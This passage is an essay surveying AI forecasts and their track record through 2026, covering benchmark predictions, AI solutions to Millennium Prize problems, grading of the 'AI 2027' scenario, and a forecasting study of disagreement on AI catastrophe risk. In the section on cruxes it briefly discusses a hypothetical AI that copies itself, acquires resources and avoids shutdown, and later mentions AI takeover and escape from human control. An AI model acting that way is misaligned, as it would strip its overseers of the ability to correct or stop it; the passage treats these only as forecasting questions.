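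Progress was also faster than forecast on the other questions. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the companies had $100 billion by July. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most people had predicted 4%.

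Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one, but the new trend continued. He also misread benchmark scores, which had been growing exponentially. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and the same growth would take a score of 10% to 20%, but he had been thinking of something more like 12%.

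His review supports the view he already held, and he chose which forecasts to include. But he also reports where he may turn out too optimistic. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which they may well not reach. And the panel's members answered the same questions in advance, so his main comparison doesn't depend on remembering a few famous predictions.

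### Mathematics in 2026

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

Less than two years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The model proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, a question that had been open for about 90 years. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and spins faster as its core shrinks, until the equations break down after a finite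 time. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

The result surprised OpenAI's own staff. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company tried the model on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems at the start of September. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. The run cost millions of dollars, and checking the proof took another 17 hours.

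The AI may not have done this entirely alone. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge for almost a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public, but the company can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If so, people contributed something to the result, but that would hardly justify a forecast that was off by 28 years.

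A median of 2054 doesn't mean the researchers ruled out 2026, and some may have given an early solution a chance of several per cent. Todd, who was paying much closer attention, gave a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, which earned him a score of 0.86. He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems whose answers people already know, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

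In 2024 an enthusiast who posts as Aidan McLau erred in the other direction, giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so he scored 0.36, while someone who had said 1% would have scored almost zero. Yet McLau was wrong by about eight months, and the median researcher by decades. A question with a single deadline can't show this, because it treats an event that happens just after the deadline like one that never happens. Asking for a date as well makes it possible to distinguish them.

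### The AI 2027 scenario against events

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors filled "AI 2027" with dates and numbers so that people could compare it with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made that comparison in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measure, they calculated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. Overall, they found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of progress in the scenario would take about a year and a half.

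The scenario's accuracy varied widely by measure. It had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best scored 74.5%. It had the leading AI company worth $500 billion in June, a valuation OpenAI reached in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario's description of AI agents was also largely accurate. It predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants but struggle to get people to use them, while specialised agents started to change programming.

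The time horizon forecast could count as either a success or a failure. The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published curve, because they had drawn it incorrectly. Critics were right that AI progress was behind the published curve, but the drawing error affected their comparison.

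The grades have improved since. In July, the authors revised the 65% figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. New results explain some of the improvement, but the authors had also removed old items from the list, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and, with them, the SWE-bench miss. Dropping outdated forecasts is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but it makes the August figure a poor grade for the whole scenario.

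The update also lists clear misses. In the scenario, China's government had brought its AI companies together and made computing power a priority by mid-2026, and the authors thought they would have heard if that had happened. Their biggest error was in forecasting how prominent a public issue AI would become, as measured by a survey. AI Digest's followers had made the same mistake. The authors wondered whether they had picked a bad survey, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before.

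The AI Futures Project may also have graded its own forecasts too harshly in one respect. It explains that "AI 2027" overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its trial with experienced developers. By the end of the year, the project's estimate had only risen to the level that "AI 2027" had assumed at the start, so the grade hardly reflects the real progress AI made in between.

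By contrast, Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that in November progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, a speed-up that came five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR's uncertain estimate is right, that forecast scores more than 0.92, about as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad.

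By then, the forecasters had changed their expected dates several times, at first to later ones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then began a shift to earlier ones. Todd notes that the scenario described what the forecasters thought was the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median, so they always thought progress would probably be slower. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which makes "AI 2027" one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, and far more accurate than its reputation among sceptics in 2025 suggested. Nobody can grade its boldest claims yet, because they concern 2027.

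### Named hits and misses

Famous predictions have done much worse than the scenario. The table gives some of the best-known claims from both camps.

| Who and when | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than them within five years | Miss |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Miss |
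| Sam Altman, January 2025 | In 2025, "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce | Miss, though "may" leaves room for argument |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Miss |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Miss |
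| Gary Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning "is hitting a wall" | Miss, if it means that progress would stall |
| Gary Marcus, December 2022 | The coming GPT-4 would still make things up and would not be AGI | Hit |
| Gary Marcus, early 2025 | No single system would do more than four of his ten tasks by the end of the year | Hit |

Hinton combined a forecast about ability with advice about jobs, and added at the time that the forecast might take ten years to come true. AI Forecast Ledger grades him on employment, where he was plainly wrong. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. Radiologists do more than read scans, so a program that read scans better than they do would not necessarily put them out of work. But by 2021 hospitals had nothing that made training radiologists pointless.

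Musk's claim is hard to grade because AI's abilities are uneven. Jessica Taylor, who compiles *2025 in AI predictions*, called it "mostly false". He has since said that an AI smarter than any human at anything might come in 2025, and "for sure" by the end of 2026, which is now a few weeks away.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Taylor took Amodei's six months to end in September 2025 and judged the claim false "in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Altman's forecast held up slightly better. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in over $500 million a year by that September, so some agents had arguably joined the workforce. But there is little sign that they materially changed what most companies produced in 2025.

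Marcus's essay about the wall gave no date or measure, so it was less exact than any of the four enthusiasts' claims. He argued that larger networks and more data would not make AI reliable, and that researchers should combine neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. A defender could point out that models still invent facts, and that the Riemann proof depended on Lean, which is such a system. Todd also attributes recent progress to four things: training on more data with more computing power, reinforcement learning, letting models reason for longer, and giving them software to act with. Marcus was attacking only the first of these in 2022. But all four are ways of improving deep learning systems, and deep learning has plainly not hit a wall.

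LeCun's example failed quickly, since chatbots trained on text were answering such questions by the end of 2022. Bender and Koller's claim about "three plus five" and the bet that Barnett and Besiroglu conceded were similar mistakes. In 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the coming results in mathematics. Marcus made a similar mistake when, according to Todd, he called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

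Sceptics do best when they predict that something won't happen by a near date. Such forecasts are usually right, for the same reason that "no change" did well in the 2022 tournament. Someone who had said every January since 1956 that AGI would not arrive that year would have a nearly perfect record, but their forecasts would give no warning of the year it did arrive. Marcus's forecast about the ten tasks deserves more credit because he named the tasks and a number in advance, and other people seriously expected more.

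### What the scores leave out

Benchmarks are overrepresented in all these records because they are easy to score. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 forecasters did worse on social effects partly because they had less good data from which to extrapolate. Such questions can also become impossible to score. AI Digest had asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasiveness, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

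The economic record so far fits what sceptics expected. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. But this is weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view over the enthusiasts', because Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect by now. Matthew Barnett, writing in 2025, did not expect American economic growth to pass 15% in any year up to 2029, yet thought that "AI 2027" would look roughly correct until about then. Revenue is the main economic measure on which the two camps might have differed. It has grown faster than almost anyone predicted, but it is weak evidence of diffusion.

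The people who grade forecasts also choose which ones to grade, and that choice can affect the results. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions. As of September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven, of which one was right and four were wrong. This record looks bad for enthusiasts partly because loud predictions tend to be extreme. Taylor makes the same point about her own collection, in which most forecasts for 2025 overestimated AI. People who expect little to happen next year seldom announce it, and few people remember when they do. Todd relied largely on a panel that had answered fixed questions, and found that most people had expected too little.

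A forecast's grade also depends on when it is graded. In June 2026 a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum graded *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It judged AI revenue to be well behind his rough projection of about $100 billion a year, since the latest reports put OpenAI's at over $25 billion and Anthropic's at about $20 billion. By Todd's figures, the two companies' combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July.

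A fixed list of questions, with every participant's answers recorded in advance, avoids most of these problems. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament closes in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. If he has, the superforecasters' 1% will score 0.98 and the AI experts' 9% will score 0.83. If he hasn't, both groups will score less than 0.01.

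## What changes people's minds

After its 2022 tournament changed few minds, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people, one subject and much more conversation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on this second project, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would bring them closer.

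### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

The institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then through a wider search.

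These sceptics doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, which is different from doubting that it will become powerful. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, compared with 88% for the concerned group. The project therefore measured beliefs about risk more than timelines, and someone who expected harmless AGI in 2030 would have belonged with the sceptics.

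The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start and the end, everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

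| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to pay attention. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, a fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason. So at most three of the six changes can have come from the discussion.

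Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups produced very similar lists. The sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, while the concerned group thought survival would require many things to go right. They also disagreed on a question whose answer wouldn't depend on whether a few people survived in remote places. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%.

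Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to more basic beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that vanished from most continents after people arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a machine do something dangerous.

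### What each group said would move it

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, observable events, usually by 2030, that would change participants' estimates of the danger. For the most promising ones, participants forecast how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. A good crux is reasonably likely to happen and would change the estimate a lot. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, which would raise her estimate to 28%. Otherwise, it would fall to 15.7%. By the project's measure, this would be among the strongest cruxes for the concerned group.

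The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. A typical pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would on average narrow that gap by roughly 5%, to about 21.5 points.

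Part of the reason is that people who are nearly certain must, to be consistent, expect to stay that way. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% is already 0.1%.

Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person in both groups gave the same estimate of the risk whether or not American economic growth averaged more than 4% a year until 2030, and whether or not AI wrote successful apps and published academic articles by itself. The concerned group gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 and the sceptics gave it 20%, so the proofs of 2026 would have surprised most of them. Yet the median sceptic's risk estimate was 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was slightly lower if it did. These estimates are about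 catastrophe, and a proof might well change the same people's timelines.

Both groups give a lot of weight to their own side's opinion. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk. Among questions due by 2030, the concerned group's most informative question was whether respected researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind signals new evidence, not because people want to conform. This is a sensible way to use other people's knowledge, but a group whose members all watch each other may be slow to react to evidence that any of them could have examined directly.

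The two sides' long-run forecasts were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would lead to at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. So although the project was about risk, a good deal of the disagreement was about speed. The sceptics expected very capable machines this century but thought it would take centuries longer for power to pass to those machines.

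This small change of opinion is not unusual for the method. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars in such projects described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave a complicated answer. Some had run joint studies that showed when each side's theory held. Participants in the AI project could not run such an experiment, and would have to wait until 2030 for the answers to most of their questions.

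### Enthusiasts who moved later and then earlier

Kokotajlo has changed his forecast dates more openly than most. The table combines the record in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* with the group's 2026 updates.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
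| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030, "lots of uncertainty though" |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | AI that replaces a company's software engineers | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

Kokotajlo's forecasts are for different milestones, so the dates don't form a single series, but he clearly moved them later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. He said he moved them later because events were running somewhat behind "AI 2027". In August 2025 he also said he broadly agreed with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt after a conversation about timelines.

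Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he was disappointed by the year's progress. He had seen good arguments that it would be very fast, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was little more than a quarter of that, and much larger training runs had not produced very large jumps. But the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days of 2024, and at the 2025 rate models would reach eight hours about eight months after GPT-5. Sceptics could fairly say that the most aggressive expectations had failed, but the trend had not slowed.

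When the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again in April 2026, it reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. Its willingness to lengthen timelines is evidence against the charge that enthusiasts only move their dates earlier, to keep people excited. The reversals also show how unsettled the forecasts are, since less than two years of news moved them years later and then earlier again.

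Some of the movement came from changes in method. The project had been using METR's time horizons to predict when AI would replace a company's programmers, but nobody knows what horizon that would take, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduced a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The method subtracts one from the speed-up and extrapolates from how fast the remainder doubles. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5, and two doublings would make them three times as fast. The new method made the project somewhat more confident but shortened its timelines only slightly.

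The large change came in November, when METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Lifland and colleagues call that report the biggest reason for their revision. To check its implications, they first extrapolated three measures to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. The share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and the speed-ups its staff reported gave mid-2028. They also ran their full model, which gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate for November, and a later date when the runs also had to match a much smaller speed-up in May.

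This agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods depend heavily on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic itself. METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, warned that their modelling might contain errors, and could not confidently explain why their earlier model had been wrong. They still think errors are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion.

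Others changed their forecasts in the same weeks. Sentinel, a forecasting group, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) connects Sentinel's revisions with AI speeding up research and possibly creating a runaway loop. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In 2025 Patel had argued that AGI was not imminent, because models could not learn on the job as people do. Paul Christiano, who had once thought AI was unlikely to win Olympiad gold by 2025, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

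These people reason carefully, and several had previously resisted very short timelines. But Mowshowitz presents their revisions as responses to the METR report, so their four announcements in one month are closer to one new piece of evidence than to four. Mowshowitz also says that many sceptics remain.

### How far apart 2027 and 2050 really are

The LEAP panel gives much later dates. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system had to do better than 90th-percentile professionals did in 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to be on sale to the public and cost no more than five times as much as a person doing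 the same work.

Both dates assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without it, the chance by 2050 drops to about 40% (80% of 50%) and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These two estimates are approximate, since the medians may come from different people. The 2027 forecast is also conditional, because it excludes futures in which companies or governments deliberately slow down.

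Part of the 23-year gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. Lifland and colleagues' date covers only AI research, while the panel's covers every office job. But they expect the broader milestone to follow quickly, so using it would add perhaps a year to their date. The panel's definition also requires that a product be on sale, that its price be acceptable and that most panellists agree. If all that took another five years, which is generous given how fast AI prices have fallen, the definitions would account for about six of the 23 years.

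The panel also answered before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs and before METR's November report. Judging by how far Kokotajlo moved after August, that news might account for another year or two of the gap. Definitions and timing together then account for about eight years. The other 15 would be a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve and how easily progress in AI research will carry over into law, medicine and management.

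That calculation uses the enthusiasts' view of how quickly one milestone follows another. A panellist could expect AI to replace AI researchers in 2032 but still need decades to master every other office job. The definition would then explain much more of the gap. Asking the panel Lifland and colleagues' question in the same words would show how many panellists expect such a delay.

The panel's answers have moved too, but slowly. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed. Of the experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one point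 of their first answer, 15% raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

The superforecasters underestimated AI more than the experts did in the 2022 tournament, and then moved their forecasts about twice as far. They now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts, and expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts' date. This is consistent with learning from their mistakes, but the averages don't show why anyone moved.

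The shift has been larger over a longer period. Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They consider this agreement a stronger signal than any single forecast, but warn that all the methods have serious limitations.

### Which evidence moved whom

Results in people's own fields seem to have the strongest effect on what they think AI can do. In 2022 Douglas Hofstadter, who had spent his career studying how minds make analogies, mocked GPT-3 for giving a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt. A year later he said that newer systems were making some of his core beliefs collapse. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said in 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away. Mathematicians' views shifted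 in 2026. Specialists can tell a routine result from a hard one without relying on a company's description, so they have less reason to suspect hype.

Experts know best how their own field differs from others. Marcus admires the Riemann proof but thinks mathematics suits machines unusually well, and a lawyer or a nurse might reasonably agree. Evidence from one field tends to change people's minds about that field first. It changes their general timelines only if they already think abilities carry over between fields.

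Personal use produces a different kind of concession. David Karpf now accepts that AI coding tools are useful but still rejects the industry's predictions. These views are consistent, because a tool can save a programmer hours without bringing AGI any closer. Using a product is good evidence that it does something worthwhile but poor evidence of how much it helps. Developers in METR's study, for example, misjudged their own speed. Personal use is even poorer evidence of what AI will do in five years.

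In *AI will not "launch" again* (2026), Joanna Bryson grants that people can now solve logistical problems on a scale that was never possible before, and she praises progress in solar energy, medicine, water supply and batteries. But she flatly denies that AI will "launch" within the six months from September 2026. In her view, superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years that people have had writing, and the urgent problems are war, inequality, sustainability and government. More capable models would not refute this argument, because she objects to treating AI as the most important development. Her forecast is easier to test, at least if "launch" means a sudden runaway improvement that everyone would notice by March 2027.

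People can change their minds more when a forecast of their own fails. Todd argued in 2025 that the four methods then driving progress would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. He could tell he had expected too little because he had attached numbers to that argument. Barnett and Besiroglu gave up their bet for a similar reason, and Kokotajlo lengthened his timelines when events fell behind a scenario he had helped write. They had all written down what they expected before they knew the result, which made their errors hard to explain away. People who had made only vague predictions could take the same events as confirmation.

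METR's report on Anthropic changed the timelines of people who already believed that AI speeding up AI research was the most important step and had been waiting for someone to measure it. It described no spectacular new ability, and a reader who thinks benchmark scores mean little would learn little from a faster rise in them. The sceptics in the 2023 project had asked for a demonstration that AI could escape human control, which a faster research programme does not provide.

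These cases are a biased sample, because people who change their minds are more likely to write essays about it than people who read the same news and keep their views. The LEAP panel includes both groups, and most of its members hardly changed their views in nine months.
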